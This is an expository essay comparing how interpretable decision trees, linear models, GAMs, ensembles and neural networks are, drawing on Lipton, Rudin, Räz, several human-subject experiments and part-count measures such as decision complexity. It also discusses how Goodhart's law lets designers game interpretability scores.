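# Measuring the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models Across Model Classes, and How the Scores Are Gamed

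## What a score of interpretability has to measure

A machine learning model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to data and that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an output, such as a probability of disease. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand such a model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". People ask for it when good accuracy is not enough. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the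 treatment that had lowered their risk.

Researchers usually discuss interpretability by model class, a family of models with the same form. Decision trees and linear models have a reputation for being readable, and neural networks for being unreadable. Several researchers have tried to replace these reputations with a model-agnostic measure, a score that can be computed for a model of any class. Such a score must measure a specific property, and the properties that people call "interpretability" differ considerably.

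### How each model class computes an output

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The reader starts at the top node, checks one condition on the input, and follows the matching branch to the next test, until a branch ends in a leaf, which holds the output. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) works through a small tree that diagnoses Covid-19 from lung capacity and the carbon monoxide in a patient's breath, both on a standardized scale. One patient's carbon monoxide level, 0.064, is below the threshold of 0.324, which leads to the left branch. The patient's lung capacity, −1.568, is below the next threshold, −1.02, which leads to a leaf marked "No Covid". Each route from the top to a leaf is one if-then rule, and every patient fits exactly one of these rules.

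A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₘxₘ. Comparing the sum with a threshold gives a yes/no answer. A logistic model instead passes the sum z through the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because a weight has no fixed effect on the probability. Raising z from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising z from 3 to 4 increases it only from 95% to 98%.

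A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve: f(x) = θ₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ). Each curve depends on a single input, so an analyst can plot every curve and read off what each input contributes at each value. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which gives the analyst more plots to read.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several simpler models, most often trees. In a random forest the trees are independent and count equally, while in boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones (*Unveiling the drivers of the Baryon Cycles with Interpretable Multi-step Machine Learning*, 2025). A reader can follow any one tree, but the output may depend on hundreds.

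A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units. Guidotti and colleagues take the usual view that neural networks and ensembles are uninterpretable.

### One function in three forms

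A majority vote over three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. This function is small enough to write out in full as a tree, a linear rule and a network.

The tree tests x₁ and then x₂. If the two agree, they already form a majority, and the branch ends in a leaf with their shared value. If they disagree, the tree tests x₃ and outputs its value. The tree has five branching nodes (one for x₁, two for x₂, two for x₃) and six leaves. The linear rule outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. The network outputs relu(s − 1) − relu(s − 2), where s is the sum of the inputs and each relu term is computed by one hidden unit. The table gives the results for all eight inputs.

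| x₁ x₂ x₃ | s | Inputs the tree tests | Tree output | Output of the rule s ≥ 2 | relu(s − 1) | relu(s − 2) | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 2 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
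| 1 1 0 | 2 | x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 3 | x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The models agree in every row, so they compute the same function, but their written forms are very different. An interpretability score can depend on the written form or on the function. A count of parts depends on the form. The tree has 11 nodes including its leaves, the rule has three weights and a threshold, and the network has eight weights and two constants. The count can differ even within a class, since a tree that tests all three inputs on every path gives the same outputs but has 15 nodes.

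A score of the function uses only inputs and outputs. One example is the fraction of inputs for which flipping x₁ changes the majority. This happens exactly when x₂ and x₃ differ, so the score is one half for the tree, the rule and the network. Any other score of this kind must also rate the three models equally, although most readers would probably prefer the rule to the network.

This matters when comparing model classes. If the score depends on the model's form, a designer can improve it by rewriting the model, whether or not that helps a reader. Rewriting doesn't improve a score that depends on the function, but such a score also leaves out the display, meaning the text, equation or diagram through which a reader sees the model. For example, the majority network becomes easy to understand once someone adds the note "outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1". The note has high faithfulness,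 meaning that it closely matches what the network computes, and adding it doesn't change the function.

Designers can also convert realistic models from one class to another. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how to convert a GAM with step-shaped curves into a decision tree no deeper than the number of curves. The conversion preserves the outputs but can change the model's size a lot. A GAM with three curves of five steps each takes 15 numbers to write down, and the corresponding tree can have up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 leaves.

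Whether models compute the same function also depends on which inputs are considered, so anyone who scores the function has to state them. The three majority models agree when every input is 0 or 1. But if every input is 0.5, then s is 1.5, the linear rule outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.5.

### What it means to understand a model

Lipton distinguishes three properties that people may mean when they call a model transparent. One of them, simulatability, concerns the model as a whole. In the strict sense, a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Simulatability can be measured by how well a reader, given the model or an explanation of it, can predict the model's output.

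Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Intuitive meanings can mislead, though. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

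Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. No such proof existed for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

The majority network shows that a model can have some of these properties without the others. A reader can simulate it by hand, and its hidden units have a meaning, since relu(s − 1) is the number of yes votes beyond one. But training isn't guaranteed to find these particular weights, and a network with the same outputs and untidier weights would be just as easy to simulate but much harder to decompose. Lipton uses the differences between these properties to dispute the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, and concludes that any claim about interpretability should be based on a specific definition.

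Lipton also distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily describing its mechanism. Examples include heat maps over images and written justifications. A second model trained to imitate human explanations may write plausible justifications that misdescribe how the first model reached its decision.

A score can also measure how well people understand either one prediction or the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these local and global interpretability. An applicant who wants to know why a bank rejected their loan application needs the local kind, and a scientist looking for the features that govern galaxy formation needs the global kind. A full decision tree of depth 10 has 1,023 branching nodes, but any single prediction uses only ten tests. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes,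 one based on the total size of the model and another on the computation behind one output. The same tree can therefore count as simple when scored by path length and too complex to understand when scored by total size, and both scores can be right for different tasks.

### Why a proxy needs a test on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels by how close they are to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the model do the real task, or part of it, with the model's help. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the model, and the experimenter measures whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by humans.

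Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants may compare two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) applies the idea to logistic models, a supposedly readable class. Participants see a small two-input logistic model beside a linearised counterpart and estimate how far and in which direction each output will move after one input changes.

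Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Instead, it measures a proxy for human understanding, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. Proxies are popular because they are easy to compute and always give the same result for the same model. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation mainly for model classes that researchers have already validated on people, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

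This condition is harder to meet than it looks when comparing models across classes. Experiments showing that people understand small trees better than large ones, and sparse linear models better than dense ones, would not establish that a tree with ten nodes is easier to understand than a linear model with twelve weights, because a node and a weight are different things to hold in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise the same problem when they ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (stored example cases). They suggest looking at the number of "cognitive chunks" in an explanation, its basic units for a human reader, and at what those chunks are and how they combine, but they offer this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. Testing a proxy that ranks trees against networks requires an experiment in which people read both.

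Such experiments are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had words in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. The search probably missed studies that describe their participants in other terms, so the true share may well be higher, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would bring it only to 7%. Some of the papers without a test claimed that their method needed none because it was explainable by design, which assumes what a test would have to establish.

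Proxies have often agreed poorly with people's judgements when researchers have compared the two. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and select the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how well the answer and the selected sentences match those that human annotators chose. In the study, 75 crowdworkers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system and 25 questions per person. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This shows that a sensible-looking proxy can be weak, but the scores grade explanations of single answers and not whole models, so the figures do not apply directly to tree size or weight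 counts.

Ratings can also mislead, because users can misjudge what helps them. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which users rated one decision aid as more helpful but performed better with the other. How well people predict outputs or find errors is stronger evidence of understanding than whether they say they understood.

### Goodhart's law

Even a proxy that passes its test on people can fail later. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to steer the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

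Researchers might collect models that other people built for ordinary reasons and find that those with better interpretability scores are easier to understand. If developers then build models to raise the score, the new models will differ from those in the original study, and the correlation may not hold for them. Schuff and colleagues looked for a weakening correlation on HotpotQA by comparing joint-F1 with human ratings over a sliding 12-month window of submissions. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and in places negative. This is the direction Goodhart's law predicts, but chance could explain much of the drop because the study covered only ten real systems, with five raters for each.

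*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. The regressional mechanism is unavoidable because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the model with the highest score also selects for favourable error. In the extremal case, the relation between proxy and goal breaks down outside the range that researchers observed. If they tested people on trees of 10 to 50 nodes, they know little about a tree of three. In the causal case, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades and the students learn nothing more. In the adversarial case, another party with its own aims, such as a vendor who must show a regulator a good interpretability score, exploits the metric.

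Optimizing a proxy can improve the goal or harm it. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and study G among cases where M exceeds a rising cutoff. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more, the expected value of G keeps rising with the cutoff. If G and ξ are also independent and G has four times the variance, that expected value approaches 0.8 times the cutoff. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign, even though the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks to zero. They also construct a case in which very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal and tend to occur where the goal is low. Pushing M upwards then drives G towards its minimum, which they call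 the strong form of the law. The effect of optimizing an interpretability score therefore depends on how large a discrepancy the optimizer can find.

Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure, whether on purpose or as a by-product of optimization. Suppose a score rewards decision trees with few nodes, and experiments have validated it for trees whose nodes each test one input variable. A designer can write a tree with two leaves and a single branching node, whose test is "does this neural network output 1?" The tree scores almost perfectly, but a reader learns no more from it than from the network alone. One safeguard is a held-out test, which the experimenter keeps from whoever is optimizing the score. In this case, the test could ask people to predict the output for new inputs with the tree in front of them.

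## Whether trees and linear models are more transparent than neural networks

A decision tree that hides a neural network in its only test is contrived, but critics of the usual ranking argue that even for ordinary models, the model's class is a poor guide to whether a person can understand it. Defenders reply that for important decisions there is almost always a simple model that works as well as an opaque one.

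### Lipton's argument against linear models

Lipton's argument is partly about size. People may disagree about how long simulating a model by hand can reasonably take, but human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees can be any size, so each class includes models too large to simulate by hand in a reasonable time. A compact neural network can be more transparent than those models. For example, a linear model with 10,000 weights requires about 20,000 multiplications and additions, which would take about 11 hours at two seconds each, while the majority network takes less than a minute.

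Lipton's other argument is about decomposability. A weight has an intuitive meaning only if its input has one. Neural networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, such as a series of blood pressure readings, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to reach similar accuracy. One might be the variance of the last 12 readings divided by their slope, and a doctor would struggle to explain what a weight of 0.3 on it means. Lipton cites earlier work on clinical time series in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step, only by giving up decomposability.

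Both arguments prove that the usual ranking has exceptions, but not that they are common. Most networks used for images or text have millions of weights or more, so nobody could simulate them either. Lipton also grants that linear models have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks and seem to have a better track record in studying the natural world.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

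Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. Rudin's premises are that post-hoc explanations of opaque models are unfaithful and that simple models usually lose little accuracy.

The explanations Rudin has in mind are separate models that imitate the original. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even good agreement on outputs doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the two models may use different inputs. In US crime data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation that uses race could match a risk score that doesn't use it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores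 from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica may have mistaken a correlation with race for dependence on it.

Rudin also argues that any explanation must be unfaithful, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. This is partly a matter of definition. The one-line note about the majority network is perfectly faithful when the inputs are 0 or 1, but Rudin would then call the network interpretable. How often explanations of larger networks are wrong, and for which inputs, is still an empirical question.

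The accuracy premise applies to structured data with meaningful features, that is, tables with columns for things like age or the number of past loans. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. But this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

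When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved performance much more. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

Rudin hypothesizes that simple models do so well because a finite dataset often allows many models with nearly the best accuracy. If this set of models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes a simple model. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since every model in a large set could be complicated. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard.

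Rudin's training methods offer a reply to Lipton's argument from size. The computer can search for the model that minimizes

error + λ × size,

where error is the fraction of training cases that the model gets wrong and size is, for example, the number of leaves in a tree. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods build trees one step at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. A long model can also give short reasons. Suppose a bank rejects any applicant who meets at least one of several hundred conditions. An applicant who has a recent missed payment and a high percentage of late accounts needs to see only the condition that combines those two facts.

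Lipton's argument about engineered inputs is harder to answer, because Rudin's accuracy premise assumes meaningful inputs. Single pixels are not meaningful, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images. Rudin's proposed solution is a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with stored parts of training photos. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was derived from.

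Lipton can also reply that requiring transparency may do more harm than good. For example, a hospital that insists on transparent models to win doctors' trust may delay improvements in care. Post-hoc explanations can also be useful, for example when a system supports a diagnosis by pointing to similar cases. But Lipton shares some of Rudin's distrust of these explanations, and warns that developers who optimize them to satisfy users may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

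### Räz's four dimensions

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz asks the narrower question of how well a person can grasp the function that a trained model computes. Räz finds that even the simplest classes, linear models and small trees, are interpretable in different ways. In a linear model, a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions and assigns a constant output to each. A reader can't infer anything about one region's output from another's, but the tree's diagram makes the whole division easy to see. With continuous inputs, the only functions that both classes can compute are constants.

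Räz identifies four dimensions of interpretability. A model becomes harder to grasp as

- the number of inputs grows,
- the model itself grows,
- the effect of a single input departs further from a straight line, and
- more inputs interact in more complex ways, so that the effect of one depends on the values of others.

A model can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A basic GAM allows no interactions but lets each curve take almost any smooth shape. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which add up products of simple hinge-shaped functions, allow some interactions but restrict the shapes. No theory determines how many interactions reduce interpretability as much as one complicated curve. Counting interactions alone wouldn't work, because a small tree can combine several inputs and still be easy to read. Räz concludes that a single degree of interpretability may be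 impossible to define.

On inputs of 0 and 1, the three majority models all compute the same function, x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃, so they tie on every dimension except size. The last term is an interaction among all three inputs. Most readers of the linear rule would never notice it, because the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ contains no interactions, and this one appears only when the rule compares the sum with 2. Räz analyses models with continuous outputs, where this complication doesn't arise.

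The four dimensions still support a partial ranking, since a model that is worse on all of them should be harder to grasp. Räz puts deep neural networks at the low end of every dimension because they usually have many inputs and parameters and are highly nonlinear, with complex interactions. The dimensions therefore support the popular ranking of a five-leaf tree above a large image network, but they don't settle whether that tree is more interpretable than a linear model with five weights.

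Räz accepts Lipton's argument about size but points out that it applies to every model class. Räz sets aside the argument about engineered inputs because it concerns how the model relates to the world, not the function. Lipton's notion of decomposability suggests the reply that a doctor who doesn't know what an input stands for may understand the shape of the function and still be unable to say why a patient received a high score.

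Rudin has less reason to object, because Rudin also denies that one definition of interpretability fits every domain. A hospital choosing a model needs to compare only the candidates for that job. Räz supports part of Rudin's recommendation: if two models are equally accurate, understanding the whole function is better than having explanations of single predictions.

### Classes, fitted models and displays

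Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate three claims. One is that trees and linear models, as classes, are more transparent than neural networks. Lipton's examples refute this if it means every tree and every network. It is much more plausible as a claim about typical models, and Räz's dimensions support that version. The classes also overlap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a neural network in the form of a GAM among its interpretable models. The network's curves start as straight lines, and training bends them only where the features require it.

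A second claim compares particular fitted models, such as a tree with five leaves and a network with 10,000 weights. Models of the same class can differ a lot in transparency, even when they are equally accurate. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes GAMs whose plots look visibly different under different settings, although their accuracy is similar. Rudin's recommendation is mostly about fitted models. It requires only one accurate, readable model for the task, so it can be right even if most trees are unreadable.

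The third claim is about models as displayed. *What do we even know about interpretability?* reports an experiment in which people used the same model in one of two logically equivalent forms, a set of and/or rules or a points score. People relied more on the points score but made more serious errors with it. When the points were not whole numbers, which made the score look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Experiments on people always test models as displayed, so a result about one tree diagram is only indirect evidence about trees.

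### An experiment with school and real estate workers

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the usual ranking in two public policy settings. In education, models used 1,044 Portuguese student records with 33 features each to predict who would fail the final year of high school and might need tutoring. In housing, they used 21,613 records from King County, Washington, with 20 features each, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

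Bell and colleagues assumed that tutors and assessors could reach only 25% of cases, so in addition to overall accuracy they measured precision at 25%, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct within the quarter of cases it scores highest. The table gives both figures for five of the models they trained, including XGBoost, a boosted ensemble of trees.

| Model | Shown to participants | Accuracy, education | Precision at 25%, education | Accuracy, housing | Precision at 25%, housing |
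|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Each setting had 168 participants from the online platform Prolific. Participants in the education study worked in primary or secondary education, and those in the housing study worked in real estate rental and leasing. Each participant saw a random forest and either the tree or the linear regression, in random order. For every model, they saw how important each feature was overall. They also saw the tree's diagram or the linear regression's formula and threshold. Some participants also received a SHAP diagram for the forest, which shows how much each feature contributed to a single prediction.

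For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house and named the feature that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall. They also answered eight questions about how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the forests and the supposedly interpretable models on either task. The p-value for predicting the output was 0.296 in both settings, and for naming the feature it was 0.087 in education and 0.108 in housing. People predicted best with the forest without SHAP in education and with the forest with SHAP in housing. The statistics also show that people found the forests less confusing than the tree and the linear regression in both settings, and felt they understood the forests better in housing, although the paper's discussion reports no difference on any of the four measures.

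People did worst on the feature task when they saw the decision tree. In education, 65 of 83 people who saw the tree named the right feature, the student's first-year grade, compared with 72 of 77 for the linear regression and 87 of 91 for the forest with SHAP. In housing, the answers for the tree split among living area (30 of 76 people), size above ground (24) and house grade (20), so most people must have been wrong. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom, even though they had information about which features mattered most. A reader can easily trace one prediction through a tree diagram but can't see from it how much each feature matters overall.

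The finding of no difference is weak because the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of model. The test for the prediction task counts only the people who got one model right and the other wrong. The published figures match an exact test on 33 such people in each setting, split 20 to 13. A significant result would have required a split of at least 23 to 10.

The study's design may also have favored the forests. Everyone saw the overall feature importances, which already gave the answer to the feature task, so a further diagram could distract people from it. In the prediction task, a teacher could guess, without learning anything about the model, that a student with a poor first-year grade would fail. No group made predictions without information about a model, so we can't tell how much of the success came from common sense. Each person also made only one prediction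 per model, about one of four students or houses.

Bell and colleagues blame the poor results for the readable models partly on information overload. Participants reported being confused about a third of the time, and in education the confused participants were much worse at predicting outputs, except with the forest that had no SHAP diagram. That exception fits the explanation, but it is based on 14 people. The causation could also run the other way, with people reporting confusion because they found the task hard.

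Bell and colleagues also suggest that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the most explainable, but their results don't establish this. The seven-point lead in precision in the housing data came from XGBoost, which no participant saw. The forest that participants saw had the same precision as the linear regression in the education data and the tree in the housing data.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake, that they tested only two settings, and that some participants misread the feature task as a question about the single case in front of them. The opaque model was a random forest in both settings, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about neural networks.

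### Newer experiments on rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger experiment with 340 people and 27,600 trials. They trained one small neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants learned about a network from an approximation of it, which was either a decision tree, the weights of a logistic model, or a mixture of the two. Each approximation agreed with the network in 90% of the cases participants saw. The researchers gave the two outputs neutral names, "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder for participants to rely on common sense.

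Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, and received feedback after each. They then tried to reverse the output in another 40 cases by changing one input. They could see the tree or the weights in only some trials.

Neither display was better on every measure. For mushrooms, people with the tree in view predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights in view. For wine, people who had learned from the weights predicted better once the display was hidden, with 72.3% correct against 63.9%. They also succeeded more often at reversing the output, in 43.6% of cases against 26.8%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did well on mushrooms because that data is less linear and because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves, though the number of leaves is a property of the fitted model,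 not its class.

These results support Bell and colleagues' conclusion that the best model to show people depends on the task and the data. But unlike Bell and colleagues, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that a diagram helped. People who learned from the tree predicted 11 to 15 percentage points better when they could see it. Practice and selection may explain the difference, since participants had 40 trials with feedback and the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Trees may therefore help people who have learned to read them but confuse many others. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have read the networks themselves, because participants saw only a tree or a set of weights representing them.

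Earlier experiments were just as mixed, with some favouring rules and others weights. A study of 1,000 people by Slack and colleagues (covered in a later section) found trees easier to follow than logistic regression. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* found that skilled participants couldn't reliably reproduce the behaviour of small logistic models from their weights. This is a problem for the claim that linear models are transparent as a class, even without a comparison to neural networks, because small logistic models are a standard example of readable models.

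Medical staff disagree about explanation formats too. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians agreed more strongly that an explanation had improved their understanding when it listed each feature's contribution (average rating 0.74) than when it gave rules (0.52). But participants in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. Both studies report opinions about the formats, and the perfusion study explicitly leaves open whether trees improve understanding.

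## Counting nodes, weights and connections

Experiments on people are slow, so most researchers who want a number for interpretability count the model's parts instead. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a model with fewer parts should be easier to follow. Within a class, this is hard to dispute at the extremes, since five rules are easier to read than 5,000. Comparing classes is harder because each class has its own kind of part.

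### What counts as a part

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists some of the usual measures: the number of non-zero weights for linear models, the depth for decision trees, and the number of regions for models that divide the inputs into regions. These measures can't be converted into one another. A tree of depth 4 and a linear model with four non-zero weights both score 4, but the tree can have 31 nodes.

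*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) puts several model classes on one scale by counting the steps needed to build a model. Each non-zero weight in a linear model, split in a tree or cluster in a clustering counts as one step. The majority rule takes three steps and the majority tree takes five. But treating a weight and a split as equal is only a convention, and the paper acknowledges that the count is an incomplete measure of interpretability.

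*Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (2025) lets an observer assign a complexity value to each kind of building block, and defines a model's complexity as the sum of these values. An observer who counts only parameters gives the majority network a 10, for its eight weights and two constants, while one who counts only nonlinear functions gives it a 2. The definition allows either choice, so the researcher still has to find out which one matches what real readers find complex.

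### Decision complexity

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) proposes decision complexity, a count for all model classes. It is the smallest number of parameters that a trained model must use to classify a new case. The researchers had a method for finding the most accurate shallow tree that also treats groups such as men and women similarly. They wanted to know how much accuracy such a tree gives up compared with more complex models, and existing counts couldn't describe both kinds of model.

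This measure counts every node in a tree, including the leaves. For a random forest, it adds up the nodes of all the trees. The score for a linear or logistic model is the number of features, plus one if the constant is included. For a neural network, it is the number of connections between units. A k-nearest-neighbours model finds the training cases most similar to the new one, and its score is the size of the training set. A support vector machine with a curved boundary uses only selected training cases, called support vectors, and its score is the number of support vectors.

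Jo and colleagues applied the measure to three datasets: 6,172 criminal records from the debate about COMPAS, 30,162 people from a 1994 US census database (Adult), and 1,000 people with good or bad credit (German). The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. The last column of the table gives their judgement of simulatability, based on argument rather than an experiment.

| Model | Unit | COMPAS | Adult | German | Simulatability |
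|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 2 | Node | 7 | 7 | 7 | High |
| Logistic regression | Feature | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-high |
| Standard decision tree | Node | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium |
| k-nearest neighbours | Training case | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 | Medium-low |
| Support vector machine | Support vector | 3,255 | 10,542 | 454 | Low |
| Neural network | Connection | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low |
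| Random forest (100 trees) | Node | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low |

The counts match the judgements for the tiny trees and the forests, but not for the models in between. On COMPAS and Adult, the network scores as simpler than the standard tree, although Jo and colleagues consider it much harder to simulate. On German, the network's score is six times the tree's. The order changes because the network's score is 100 × (features + 1) regardless of the amount of data, while a standard tree tends to add nodes as the data grow. Using 200 hidden units instead of 100 would raise the COMPAS network's score to 1,400, above the tree's.

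The units also contain very different amounts of information. A training case in the COMPAS data, which has six feature values and an outcome, counts as one unit, and so does a branching node, which has a choice of feature and a threshold.

Jo and colleagues concluded that their shallow trees are among the most interpretable models, but that this interpretability comes with lower accuracy. With the same limit on how differently a model may treat the groups, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their trees. This difference in accuracy doesn't depend on the counts. It may overstate the accuracy lost, because the search for trees of depth 3 often ran out of time before finding the best one, and they trained the Adult trees on only 2,700 cases.

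### The majority vote under decision complexity

The majority tree scores 11 for its nodes, the network scores 8 for its connections, and the linear rule scores 3 for its weights, or 4 if its threshold is counted. Decision complexity therefore ranks the network as simpler than the tree.

This result depends on counting conventions that make little difference to a reader. If the count left out the leaves, as *The Price of Interpretability* does, the tree would score 5 and beat the network. The tree would also beat the network if it were redrawn with six nodes. Its two x₃ nodes perform the same test with the same results, so both branches can lead to one shared node, and the diagram needs only one leaf for each output.

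The tree does even better if we take the definition of decision complexity literally. Jo and colleagues counted the whole tree, which doesn't match their definition, because a reader needs only the nodes on one path to make a prediction. In the majority tree, that path has two or three tests and a leaf, an average of 3.5 nodes over the eight inputs. The network uses all eight connections for every prediction.

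*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses the average number of tests per prediction, because a count of all nodes might penalize an accurate tree that handles most cases with a few tests and needs long paths only for a few outliers. The paper also scores neural networks this way, by fitting a tree that imitates the network and measuring the tree's average path. This gives networks and trees the same unit, but the score measures the imitating tree, not the network, and it will be high for any function that trees need long paths to represent.

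Majority votes are such functions. With 11 voters instead of three, the linear rule needs 11 weights and the network 24 connections, while the smallest possible tree has 1,847 nodes and tests at least six inputs on every path. Here the count of parts is informative, because a connection could not plausibly be 77 times as much work as a node. With three voters, the order of the tree and the network reverses as soon as a connection is 1.4 times as much work as a node.

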